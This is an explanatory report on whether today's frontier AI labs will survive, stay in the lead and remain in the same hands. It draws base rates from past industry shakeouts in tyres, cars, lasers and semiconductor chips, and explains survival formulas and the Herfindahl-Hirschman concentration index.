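# Firm survival in past technology booms and who will control frontier AI

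## What it means for an AI company to survive, lead and stay in the same hands

A small number of companies make the most capable AI models. These models are general-purpose, meaning one system can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training one takes a great deal of money, hardware and skilled labour. A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own general-purpose models. A frontier lab is a lab whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. The cut-off for "among the most capable" is a matter of choice, so any count of frontier labs has to state the one it uses.

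Will the companies that now build the most capable AI still do so in three, five or ten years, and how many such companies will there be? Forecasters have worked on versions of this question since at least May 2023, when dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The 67 participants' running estimate was six. A related Metaculus question was about how many new labs, before 2030, would be among the leaders within two years of their founding. The 33 forecasters there gave a 45 percent chance to two or three such labs and a 41 percent chance to one or none. The two answers can vary independently, since the number of leading labs can stay at six while the labs themselves change.

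One way to study who will control frontier AI is to count how many leading firms lasted through earlier technology booms. This is difficult because a firm can survive but lose its lead or change hands.

### Survival, leadership and control

Whether a company survives as a business, whether it stays at the frontier, and whether the same people control it are separate questions. A change of control is a transfer of the power to appoint a company's directors or direct its decisions.

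An imaginary company, Larkfield, has one of the world's best models, and its two founders appoint most of its board. Larkfield might run short of money, accept a rescue investment that gives new investors control of the board, cut its training budget and keep selling an ageing model to insurers. The business would survive, but the founders would lose control and the company would fall behind the frontier. Alternatively, a cloud-computing company might buy Larkfield, dissolve it and move its researchers to a new division to continue the same line of models. Larkfield would no longer exist and its founders would lose control, but the work would stay at the frontier. Or a larger rival might hire nearly all of Larkfield's researchers and license its technology without buying the company, which is known as a hire-and-license deal. The founders would still control Larkfield, but it would have little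 left besides some patents and an office lease.

A firm exits a market when it closes, goes bankrupt, is sold, merges or withdraws. Larkfield exits when the cloud company buys it, or when the hire-and-license deal leaves it with no models to train or sell. It does not exit when it continues under new investors with an outdated product, although a customer who wanted the best model, or a regulator who had trusted the founders, would consider the old Larkfield gone.

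*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on national access to frontier AI, describes the frontier labs as commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. It predicts that a lab that could no longer trade would probably be bought rather than close, and that its operating costs and pace of development would change. The article makes this prediction in passing and doesn't support it with a count of cases. If it is right, a forecast that considered only closures would miss most of what could happen to these companies.

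These distinctions bear on safety commitments, which are a lab's public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or restraint. Some are legally binding. Others are voluntary, such as the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which sets no penalties (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as whoever runs the company is willing to keep it, so new owners may drop it. A lab that falls behind may keep its commitments while firms that never made any build the most capable models. Keeping a commitment may also affect who leads. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports an objection from inside the industry that a lab which slows its capabilities research may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

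### From past exits to a forecast

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If an earlier industry had 40 firms at the height of its boom and 12 were still independent producers five years later, the base rate of five-year survival for that class is 30 percent. A narrower class, such as the ten largest firms, could have a very different rate, and calculating both rates would not show which class AI companies resemble more.

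A five-year figure does not directly answer a question about three years or ten. For that, a forecaster converts it into a yearly exit rate, *h*: the share of the firms present at the start of a year that exit during it. (Economists call the underlying risk the hazard rate.) If *h* is the same every year, a firm has a chance of 1 − *h* of getting through one year, (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*) of getting through two, and so on. The share of firms that survive *t* years is therefore

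S(t) = (1 − h)^t

and, turned round, the same formula recovers the yearly rate from a five-year survival figure:

h = 1 − S(5)^(1/5)

In the example, S(5) is 0.30. Its fifth root is 0.786, so *h* is about 21.4 percent a year. At that rate, the first formula gives 49 percent of the firms surviving three years and 9 percent surviving ten. The rate is higher than the 14 percent a year found by dividing the 70 percent loss by five, because each year's exits come out of a smaller group than the last. At 14 percent a year, 47 percent of the firms would remain after five years, instead of 30 percent.

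| Yearly exit rate | Survive 3 years | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

Multiplying S(t) by the number of firms at the start gives the expected number of those firms that survive to time t. The industry's total will also include firms that entered later. If one financial crash can make several labs fail together, the number of survivors is more likely to be far above or far below the expected number than if the labs' risks were independent.

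*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) supports a roughly constant *h*. It followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Some earlier researchers had held that young firms die more often because they lack experience and connections, others that starting capital protects them for a while, and others that old firms grow rigid. The paper found that a roughly constant rate fitted the data well whatever a company's age or business sector, with about half of any group gone after a decade or so. The main exception was that fewer companies disappeared in their first years on the market than a constant rate would predict.

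That finding has two limits that matter for a young industry. A company entered the data when it began to report sales as a listed firm, which can be long after its founding, so the finding is weak evidence about start-ups. And a risk that does not vary with a company's age can still change from year to year. In a shakeout, the number of producers falls sharply while the industry's output keeps growing, so many firms exit at around the same time. If 5 percent of firms exit in each of four years and half of the remainder exit in the fifth, about 41 percent survive all five years, which the formula converts to a steady exit rate of 16 percent a year. A forecaster who used that rate would predict 58 percent survival after three years, when the true figure was 86 percent.

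In the same study, Daepp and colleagues estimated a disappearance rate of 0.099 a year, or a half-life of about seven years, when they fitted their curve only to companies that had both appeared and disappeared within the period. That calculation left out companies still trading in 2009, which were disproportionately long-lived. Including them lowered the estimated rate to 0.058 and raised the half-life to about twelve years. Any history of a boom compiled from its famous failures will likewise understate how long companies last.

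Survival rates also depend on what counts as an exit. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent of the disappearances that Daepp and colleagues recorded, and bankruptcy for only 4.5 percent. At an annual exit rate of 0.058, about 56 percent of companies last ten years. Excluding mergers and acquisitions lowers the rate to about 0.032 and raises ten-year survival to 73 percent, on the rough assumption that the companies involved would otherwise have faced the same risks as the rest. Official statistics often exclude them. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts an enterprise "death" only when no other enterprise is involved, which rules out mergers, takeovers and break-ups. *Business Dynamics in Europe*, an OECD study of nine EU countries, found that company records make it hard to distinguish real entries and exits from mergers, ownership changes and changes of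 legal form, and that this could have sizeable effects on the results. Survival rates from different sources may therefore not measure the same event. For the question of who controls frontier AI, the more useful definition is the wider one, which counts mergers and acquisitions as exits.

The same formula applies whichever event a forecaster chooses. If *h* is the yearly chance of dropping out of the leading group, S(t) is the share of today's leaders that will still lead; if *h* is the yearly chance of a change of control, S(t) is the share that will still be in the same hands. Each rate needs its own evidence, and a table of bankruptcies supplies neither. Economists study the length of leadership separately. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, compared 23 years of data on 45 Japanese industries with a benchmark model in which a firm's next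 move depends on its present position and not on how it got there. In at least some of the industries, leaders stayed in front for longer than the benchmark implied. A constant rate for loss of leadership may therefore be too pessimistic about incumbents in such industries.

### Measuring how concentrated a market is

Turnover happens when other firms replace the leading ones, whether or not the number of leading firms changes. Consolidation happens when the number of independent firms falls or the largest firms' share of the market rises. An industry can have either without the other. If five new companies displace five old ones, turnover is complete but there has been no consolidation.

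A plain count of firms is a poor measure of consolidation, because it gives a company with 2 percent of sales the same weight as one with 60. The standard alternative is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. For five firms with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, the calculation runs:

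40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850

A score of 2,850 means that this five-company market is about as concentrated as one with 3.5 equal-sized firms, since 10,000 divided by 2,850 is about 3.5. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation to the economist Adelman.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classifies a US market with an HHI above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies scores from 1,000 to 1,800 as "moderately concentrated". A score of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. Five equal firms score 2,000, and unequal shares raise the score, so every market with five or fewer competitors is highly concentrated by this standard, however fiercely they compete. With six or more, the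 classification depends on their market shares.

The HHI can also be used to measure the effect of a merger. When firms with shares *a* and *b* combine, it rises by 2*ab*. If the firms with 15 and 10 percent in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 300, to 3,150, and the equivalent number of equal firms would fall from 3.5 to 3.2. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 percent of the market. The companies may try to rebut this presumption. It would not apply to a merger of the two smallest firms, with 10 and 5 percent, because that would add exactly 100 points.

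These thresholds are conventions. The agencies used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and went back to 1,800 in 2023, so a market of five equal firms counted as highly concentrated in 2009, did not in 2011, and does again now. In February 2025, after the change of administration, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wrote in a memo that the commission would keep using the 2023 guidelines until it adopted any revision. The guidelines also apply to AI companies. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported an FTC lawyer's remark that they were helping the agency judge AI mergers in a volatile field.

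An HHI also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites research finding that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. For AI, analysts must first choose what to measure shares of. Revenue, users and computing power would each give a different index, and a lab that had built the world's best model but not yet sold it would have no market share by revenue.

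## Choosing past industries to compare with AI

A forecast based on past booms depends on which booms it uses. Nearly 20 percent of American tyre makers left the industry each year during the 1920s, about twice the usual rate for American manufacturers a few decades later. Economists have followed many industries from the first sale to maturity, and their findings help identify which ones AI resembles.

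### How the number of producers rises and falls

In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of 46 new products, among them zippers, penicillin, computers and tyres. Usually a few firms sold the product at first, many others joined them, and the number of producers then fell sharply before settling at a lower level. Gort and Klepper divided this history into five stages, according to whether more firms were joining or leaving. Agarwal and Gort later measured these stages for 25 products in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (1996).

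| Stage | Average length | Firms entering per year | Firms exiting per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few sellers | 10 years | 39% | 8% |
| 2. Rapid growth in numbers | 19 years | 21% | 5% |
| 3. Plateau | 6 years | 6% | 7% |
| 4. Shakeout | 17 years | 5% | 11% |
| 5. Maturity | 15 years, up to 1991 | 9% | 6% |

A product that went through every stage was therefore about 35 years old, on average, when its shakeout began. At these exit rates, 77 percent of producers would survive five years of the rapid-growth stage and 56 percent would survive five years of the shakeout. The number of producers falls in a shakeout both because more firms leave and because far fewer enter.

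The 35-year average is little help in predicting when a shakeout in AI might begin, because the range is so wide. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) uses data from Gort and Klepper in which shakeouts began anywhere from 2 years after a product's introduction (fluorescent lamps) to 63 years after it (zippers). Shakeouts tended to come sooner where prices fell faster. Penicillin's price fell by 57 percent a year and its shakeout began after seven years, while zipper prices fell by only 4 percent a year. But this comparison rests on eight products, and electric shavers fit it badly, since their prices fell by only 5 percent a year and their shakeout began after eight years.

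The timing also depends on which year is counted as an industry's start. Gort and Klepper dated television from 1929, which made the industry 33 years old at its shakeout. Jovanovic and Tse also tried data that put the first commercial sales in 1947, and counted only eight years from the industry's take-off to the middle of the shakeout. Similarly, in late 2026 the AI industry is four years old if it began with the release of ChatGPT, and about eleven if it began with the founding of OpenAI.

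### Cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin

Klepper later studied four American industries with severe shakeouts: cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper reports that the number of carmakers fell from a peak of 272 to 9, tyre makers from 278 to 43, and television makers from 105 to 21.

Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, used trade directories to trace the tyre industry year by year. The industry had 157 producers in 1917. Another 249 firms entered over the next five years, and the number of producers peaked at 278 in 1922. By 1929 only 122 were left, although output had grown strongly, and by 1950 there were 49. On average, 7.6 percent of firms left each year up to the peak, and 19.7 percent left each year from then until 1930. A forecaster who used the earlier rate in 1922 would have expected 67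 percent of tyre makers to survive the next five years, while the later rate implies 33 percent.

Tyre firms that entered the industry before 1917 lasted 13 years on average, while those that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted seven, and more than 56 percent of the later group were gone within five years. Early entrants were also more likely to become leaders. By Klepper's count, 11 of the 105 tyre firms that entered by 1911 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In television, 7 of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, but only 1 of the 84 that entered over the next nine years did. Still, about nine in ten early entrants in each industry never became leaders.

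Many of the early leaders came from related businesses. Radio companies led in television, drug and chemical companies in penicillin, and rubber companies in tyres. When television began, the United States had 265 radio makers. Those that were large, had long experience and made radios for the home were more likely to enter television and lasted longer in it. In cars, many of the later leaders were spin-offs, companies founded by people who had worked for existing producers. Klepper found that spin-offs did better than other start-ups, and that the best companies produced the best spin-offs. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is a spin-off in this sense.

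The tyre industry gives two very different base rates for predicting who will control AI, depending on whether we count every firm or only the leaders. Most tyre makers disappeared, but Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone, U.S. Rubber and the smaller Fisk were already the five largest before 1910 and still led in the 1920s. The biggest four had 79 percent of the market by 1931. Most of today's frontier labs will be gone in five years if they are like the average tyre maker of 1922, but nearly all will remain if they are like the five leaders. Leaders in other industries were less secure. Locomobile was an early leader among carmakers, but Ford, Buick and Chevrolet all rose to the top later.

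### Why firms disappear while sales grow

An invention can cause a shakeout if it makes large firms more efficient and is difficult to adopt. Jovanovic and MacDonald modelled this in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994). An initial invention creates the industry. A later one raises the most efficient firm size and attracts a burst of newcomers who hope to master it. The firms that succeed expand, their extra output pushes the price down, and firms that failed to adopt the invention leave. For tyres, the paper identified the later invention as the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixed rubber with chemicals. The equivalent in AI would be a training method that favoured much larger labs but that only some of them could get to work. Labs would exit after a breakthrough with a known date, and a lab's survival would depend on mastering it.

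Buenstorf and Klepper tested this explanation with a list of 12,610 American tyre patents. If tyre makers had needed to innovate to use the mixer, they should have taken out patents on it around the start of the shakeout. Only 17 patents referred to Banbury. Fifteen were by the machine's inventor, Fernley Banbury, and 14 of those belonged to his employer, which sold the mixer to tyre makers and helped them adapt it. Tyre makers did much more to develop the cord tyre, a longer-lasting design that grew from 10 percent of sales in 1917 to nearly all of them by 1925. They held 65 of the patents that mentioned it.

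Utterback and Suárez (1993) proposed instead that a shakeout begins when an industry settles on a standard version of its product, which they called a dominant design. Until then, firms try different versions and avoid buying specialised machinery that might become obsolete, so a newcomer with a good design can still enter. After that, firms compete to make the standard product cheaply, and those that are bad at production leave. For AI, this theory predicts that new labs will stop appearing once the industry agrees on how to build a model. It has arguably agreed on the basics already, since most large language models use the transformer, a neural-network design published in 2017. New labs kept appearing for years after that, so either the transformer is not the dominant design or the theory does not fit AI well.

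Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared explanations across the four industries and concluded that neither particular inventions nor dominant designs triggered the shakeouts. If Utterback and Suárez were right, innovation in production methods should increase around the time firms begin to leave. AcaWiki's summary of the paper reports that such innovation rose for many years in cars and tyres, starting at or before the shakeout. In televisions and penicillin, it was greatest at the beginning and then declined.

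Klepper's own explanation, published in 1996, needs no triggering event. Research that cuts the cost of each unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units. Suppose a $10 million project cuts costs by $1 a unit. A company that sells 20 million units comes out $10 million ahead, while a company that sells 5 million loses $5 million. Klepper (2002), in *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly*, used a model of this kind to study the four industries. As Buenstorf and Klepper set it out, the average cost of firm *i* in period *t* is

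c_it = c_t − a_i g(r_it)

Here c_t is a cost common to all firms, r_it is what the firm spends on research, and a_i is how good it is at research. The function g gives the saving from that spending, with diminishing returns. A firm that makes Q units gains a_i g(r) Q from its research and pays r for it, so it should keep increasing its spending until

a_i g′(r) Q = 1

A firm gains from doing more research until another dollar of it saves only one dollar across the firm's whole output. Firms with more output can do more research before reaching that point, so they earn more on each unit and expand, which lowers the price. Eventually the price is too low for any newcomer to make a profit, and entry stops. As the large firms continue to grow, the late entrants that are worst at research leave first.

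In this model every firm can copy its rivals' innovations for free one period later, but the shakeout still happens because the large firms gain a new advantage in each period. By the same logic, small AI labs might not survive merely by copying the leaders quickly. The theory predicts that the labs with the most sales can afford the most research and will gradually force out the others, starting with recent entrants.

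The tyre data support part of this explanation. Among 162 tyre makers listed in 1920, those that made cord tyres had a 52 percent lower yearly risk of exit than the rest. The largest cord producers had a 43 percent lower risk than the smallest, but size made little difference among firms that did not make cord tyres. A large AI lab that missed a major change in technology might also get little protection from its size. According to AcaWiki's summary, Klepper and Simons found that no theory fitted all the evidence from the four industries. The evidence overall favoured increasing returns to research, but these returns did not consistently explain the patterns of innovation.

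A shakeout could also be the delayed result of too many firms entering at once. In a theory by Horvath and colleagues, good results at existing firms attract many new firms, which learn only by experience whether they can compete, and the weak ones leave at around the same time. This could easily happen after an investment boom. But the theory implies that a firm's risk of exit depends on its age, not its technology, and Buenstorf and Klepper found lower exit rates among cord producers even after accounting for age.

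### Why the laser shakeout took 35 years

The laser industry shows that a research-intensive industry can take decades to consolidate. The number of American laser producers rose for about 35 years. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018) report that it then fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007, while sales continued to grow. In 1995, a forecaster could reasonably have cited lasers as an industry without shakeouts.

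*Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) explains the long rise in the number of laser producers by treating the industry as a collection of submarkets, each with its own products and customers. A carbon dioxide laser for cutting sheet metal could not replace a helium-neon laser for reading barcodes. New kinds of laser brought in new producers without driving out the old ones, and a firm left the industry only when all its submarkets had disappeared. Success in one submarket gave a firm little advantage in the others, so Klepper's squeeze did not begin.

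Around 1988, semiconductor lasers became a practical power source for solid-state lasers, which use a crystal to produce light. This made solid-state lasers much smaller and more efficient. Manufacturers could also convert the lasers' light to many wavelengths, so solid-state lasers began to replace several kinds of gas and dye laser. *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) attributes the shakeout to this merging of submarkets, although the number of producers kept rising for another eight years after the merging began.

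A general-purpose AI model is more like the later solid-state lasers than the earlier specialised ones, because the same model serves very different customers. This is a reason to expect a shakeout among labs. It would be a weaker reason if customers in medicine, law and engineering came to need separate models that could not replace one another.

### Survival rates in ordinary industries

Exit rates from a few well-known industries need to be compared with those from ordinary industries. Agarwal and Gort cite Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson's study of 387 American manufacturing industries, which used census data from 1963 to 1982. The table shows five-year survival rates calculated from that study's exit rates and from those for the new products and tyre makers.

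| Group | Yearly exit rate | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers, 1963–82 (Agarwal and Gort) | 8.5–10% | 59–64% |
| Makers of 25 new products, all stages (Agarwal and Gort) | 8% | 66% |
| Makers of the same products, shakeout stage (Agarwal and Gort) | 11% | 56% |
| US tyre makers, 1905–22 (Buenstorf and Klepper) | 7.6% | 67% |
| US tyre makers, 1922–30 (Buenstorf and Klepper) | 19.7% | 33% |

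About three-quarters of the listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied lasted five years, a higher share than in any of these groups. These companies were larger than most businesses, and size considerably affects such figures. Agarwal and Gort note that including small firms roughly doubled the rates of entry and exit in Canadian manufacturing. Rates for all new businesses, most of which are small, would therefore probably overstate the risk to a frontier lab with billions of dollars in funding.

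Gort and Klepper counted an exit when a firm stopped making the product, even if it still made other products. That definition suits a forecast about frontier AI, because a technology company that stopped training its own models would count as an exit even if the rest of its business did well.

### Deciding which cases to include

The best comparisons for AI are industries in which each generation of the product cost more to develop than the last. Klepper's theory is about firms whose sales are too small to pay for the research they need to keep up, so an industry with a cheap, unchanging product would be poor evidence about that risk. Tyres meet this condition only moderately. Cord tyres required special machinery, and only ten firms made them in 1917, but at least 122 did by 1920. Chipmaking is a much better match because the cost of a new factory has risen with each generation.

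The industry should also have had large economies of scale. *The Pre-Producers* (Jovanovic, 2004) predicts a big shakeout when the first few successful firms can supply the whole market and many approaches look plausible beforehand, and gives cars and the internet as examples. Many standard cases come from manufacturing, though, and *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014) points out that economies of scale tend to matter less in services. AI companies sell a service, but training a model is a large fixed cost that they can spread over all their users, so manufacturing cases are still relevant.

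Buyer lock-in, the difficulty customers have in switching suppliers, can keep a company in business after it falls behind. In Buenstorf and Klepper's model, customers who adopt cord tyres stay with their old supplier if it makes them and otherwise go elsewhere. If switching suppliers were very difficult, some would stay anyway, and the supplier could survive for years with an outdated product. An industry with strong lock-in may therefore give a good estimate of how long labs will remain in business but a poor one of how long they will stay at the frontier. Phone operating systems are a useful case because a buyer's existing apps make switching harder.

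The type of company matters as much as the type of industry. A start-up that lives on outside investment can run out of money, whereas a division of a large technology company can draw on profits from other products. The parent can also close the division even when the parent is financially healthy. The ability to bear losses may be especially valuable in a shakeout. In the model that Hünermund and colleagues fitted to the penicillin industry, firms tried to outlast one another during the shakeout because the survivors would keep the profits.

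Suppose an industry has ten divisions with a 5 percent yearly exit rate and ten start-ups with a 20 percent rate. After five years, about eight divisions and three start-ups would remain. Applying the average rate of 12.5 percent to all twenty firms gives about ten survivors, close to the correct eleven. But it would also make start-ups half of the survivors instead of about 30 percent, which is a serious error in a forecast of who controls AI.

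Klepper described cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin as extreme cases, so a forecast based only on them would overstate the danger. In *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, Agarwal (1998) followed 33 products up to 1991 and found no peak in the number of producers for seven of them, including contact lenses and ballpoint pens. Some of these may have been too young to have peaked, as lasers were at the time; video cassette recorders had been on sale for less than 20 years. Among products that did have a shakeout, the average exit rate during it was far below the tyre industry's.

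Counting only firms that reached production overstates newcomers' chances of survival. Jovanovic cites Carroll and Hannan's finding that about 90 percent of would-be carmakers at the end of the nineteenth century never sold a car. If 10 of every 100 such ventures reached production and half of those lasted another five years, the survival rate would be 50 percent for producers but 5 percent for all ventures. The producers' rate is the right one for labs that already have a leading model, but forecasts for a start-up that has raised money and released nothing need to include the ventures that never sold a car.

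## Counting survivors among chipmakers

A base rate drawn from chipmaking depends heavily on which chips a forecaster counts. The number of major companies making DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory, fell from 20 in the mid-1990s to six by 2021. The semiconductor industry also sells logic chips (the processors that do the computing) and many other parts, such as sensors and power controllers. Across all chips, the largest company's share of sales stayed near 15 percent for about forty years from 1972.

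### From vacuum tubes to integrated circuits

The basic component of electronics changed twice between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and then integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, replaced single transistors. Each change tested whether the leading makers of the old component could also lead in the new one.

AT&T, whose laboratories invented the transistor, licensed the patents widely and invited other companies to learn how to make it. Time's *Transistor Transition* (1958) counted 81 companies that had entered the field in ten years. Fifty had given up or were slipping fast, and only a dozen or so were strong competitors. This happened while the market was growing quickly. American transistor sales rose from about 29 million units in 1957 to 608 million in 1965.

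*The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reproduces rankings of the ten leading American chip sellers in four different years, which show how many leaders kept their places.

| Period | Still in the top ten at the end | Yearly rate of dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–60 | 9 of 10 | 2% |
| 1960–65 | 7 of 10 | 7% |
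| 1965–75 | 5 of 10 | 7% |
| Whole period, 1955–75 | 3 of 10 | 6% |

The three that lasted were Texas Instruments, Motorola and RCA. The first list covers transistors, the next two cover all semiconductors, and the last covers integrated circuits, so some of the turnover comes from the change in products. This is acceptable when asking who leads in the newest technology, but the rates are unsuitable for estimating how long a company keeps its lead in a single product.

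The tube makers did well at first. RCA, General Electric, Sylvania, Philco and Westinghouse were among the top ten transistor sellers of 1955. By 1959, AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight tube makers together had only 37 percent of chip sales, according to figures that Langlois and Steinmueller take from John Tilton's 1971 study. By 1975, RCA was the only one of the old tube makers in the top ten.

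They fell behind despite being well funded. In 1959 the same nine companies received 78 percent of the government's research funding for semiconductors and accounted for half of the industry's own research spending. Langlois and Steinmueller favour Wilson, Ashton and Egan's explanation that chips were a small part of these companies' business and got little attention from senior managers. At Texas Instruments, Motorola and Fairchild, the chip division dominated the company's strategy. RCA and Westinghouse may also have lost ground by assigning staff to military miniaturisation projects that failed.

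A rich parent company can keep a division operating through losses, but this history suggests it may do little to keep the division ahead of its competitors. General Electric and Westinghouse remained large companies long after they dropped out of the chip rankings.

Several of the new leaders were spin-offs, like those Klepper found among carmakers. Eight employees left William Shockley's transistor company in 1957 to start Fairchild's semiconductor business. Robert Noyce, one of the eight, left Fairchild in 1968 and co-founded Intel, which was fourth in the 1975 ranking.

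The rankings cover only American companies that sold chips to others. They omit IBM, which by the 1970s was the world's largest producer of integrated circuits but made them for its own computers. A count of companies that sell access to AI models would similarly miss a lab that kept its best model for internal use. The rankings also omit foreign companies. Dataquest's *Industry and Technology Overview* (1986) ranked NEC first in the world for 1985 and listed five Japanese companies in the top ten.

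### Price wars in memory chips

One company's DRAM chips can usually replace another's, so manufacturers compete mainly on the cost of storing each bit of data. Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, and 16 companies were making DRAM by mid-1979. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that American companies had up to 95 percent of the market for the first generation of chips, which stored one kilobit each, but never more than 8 percent of the market for the 256-kilobit chips introduced in 1982. When prices collapsed in 1985, all but two of the American companies that sold chips on the open market stopped making DRAM. Intel was one of those that stopped, and it later did very well in processors.

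Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics companies, which could pay for new factories during a downturn. The more specialised American companies had to cut investment when sales fell, so they lacked capacity when demand recovered. Belonging to a larger company had not saved the tube makers' chip businesses, but it was an advantage in DRAM, where the product was standard and success depended on continuing to build factories. Whether it would help an AI lab may depend on whether the AI industry comes to resemble DRAM or the earlier chip market in which the tube makers failed.

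The Japanese companies lost their lead in turn. They had more than 70 percent of the DRAM market until around 1990 and about 10 percent by 2008. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) dates Fujitsu's departure to 1998, Toshiba's to 2001 and Mitsubishi's to 2002. Hitachi and NEC combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form Elpida.

From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, these companies presented most of the new DRAM designs at the industry's main chip design conference, where the American company Micron presented none. But Micron was better at making existing chips smaller, so it could cut more of them from each silicon wafer. By 1997 its 16-megabit chip was a fifth of the size of NEC's 1991 version, while NEC's own had shrunk by less than a third by 1996. A company can apparently be at the frontier of research and still lose its business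 to one that makes an adequate product more cheaply.

The most destructive price war began after a shortage in 2006. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) explains why companies kept expanding while they lost money. Larger factories and newer equipment reduced the cost of each chip, so a company that stopped investing would be at a disadvantage when prices recovered. Every company had this incentive, and together they produced far more than customers wanted.

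In 2006 DRAM makers earned unusually high profits, expected Microsoft's Windows Vista to increase demand for memory, and could borrow easily. Taiwan's financial sector alone provided its DRAM makers with about $25 billion. Vista increased demand much less than they had hoped, and prices fell sharply in 2007. Samsung, the market leader, responded by making 31 percent more chips in the second quarter than a year earlier. During 2008 the price of one common chip fell from $2.29 to $0.58, and some chips sold for less than the cost of their materials. The industry lost $8 billion in the first nine months of that year.

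Qimonda, a German producer, declared bankruptcy in January 2009. Elpida might have followed soon afterwards, but a Japanese state bank bought 30 billion yen of its shares and the company borrowed another 110 billion yen, mostly from private banks. It still filed for bankruptcy protection about three years later, in February 2012, with debts of $5.6 billion, and Micron completed its purchase of the company in 2013. Taiwan's government proposed combining the local producers into a new company that it would partly own. The plan failed because of conflicts among the companies and their investors, and most of the producers eventually left the industry.

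High profits during the boom did not predict which companies would do well. Powerchip, a Taiwanese producer, had an operating margin of 43 percent at the end of 2006, the highest of the six companies in Lee's comparison and well above Samsung's 31 percent. In March 2009 it was using 23 percent of its factory capacity, while Samsung was using 89 percent. Samsung had large cash reserves and did its own research, whereas Powerchip depended on a partner for new technology. A forecaster looking at AI labs during a boom should probably give more weight to debt and cash than to current profit margins.

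By 2021, according to IC Insights (2022), Samsung had 44 percent of the market, SK Hynix 28 percent and Micron 23 percent. Their combined share was 94 percent before rounding. These figures give an HHI of about 3,260, equivalent to a market with 3.1 equal firms. Counting all six major suppliers as equals would make the market look about half as concentrated as it was.

Lee predicted in 2015 that the industry would be stable from then on. No new company had started making DRAM between 2000 and 2014, and the three main survivors were limiting their expansion. A competitive chip factory had cost $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion by 2004, which was more than venture capitalists could provide. Lee was right that the same three companies would stay in front, at least up to 2021. But the boom-and-bust cycle continued, with DRAM sales falling by 37 percent in 2019 and rising by 42 percent in 2021.

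There was also a new producer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which started in Hefei, China, in 2016. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, put its market share at a few percent in the early 2020s and thought it could plausibly catch up. They noted that DRAM's standard connections make it easy for customers to try a new supplier. Lee's argument about entry costs mainly concerned what private investors could afford, whereas CXMT had government backing.

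### Leaving the frontier without going bankrupt

According to an often-repeated industry count, more than 20 companies made leading-edge logic chips around 2001. Wong and Plummer counted three by 2023: Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel. Many of the others are still in business. They stopped investing in the newest manufacturing processes or gave up their factories, and continued to sell other things.

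The main reason was the cost of each new generation. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, estimates that a leading-edge factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s, a few billion in the early 2000s, and $10 billion to $20 billion or more by the mid-2020s. One of the newest machines for printing circuits costs over $400 million. Manufacturers have to commit this money years before they know how many customers they will have or whether the process will work well.

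GlobalFoundries is an example of a company that left the frontier. It began in 2009 with the factories of the processor company AMD, which no longer wanted to pay for its own manufacturing. It later bought Chartered Semiconductor in Singapore and, in 2015, took over IBM's chip factories, so three former manufacturers had become one. GlobalFoundries planned to start early production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, but stopped developing the process in August that year. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.)

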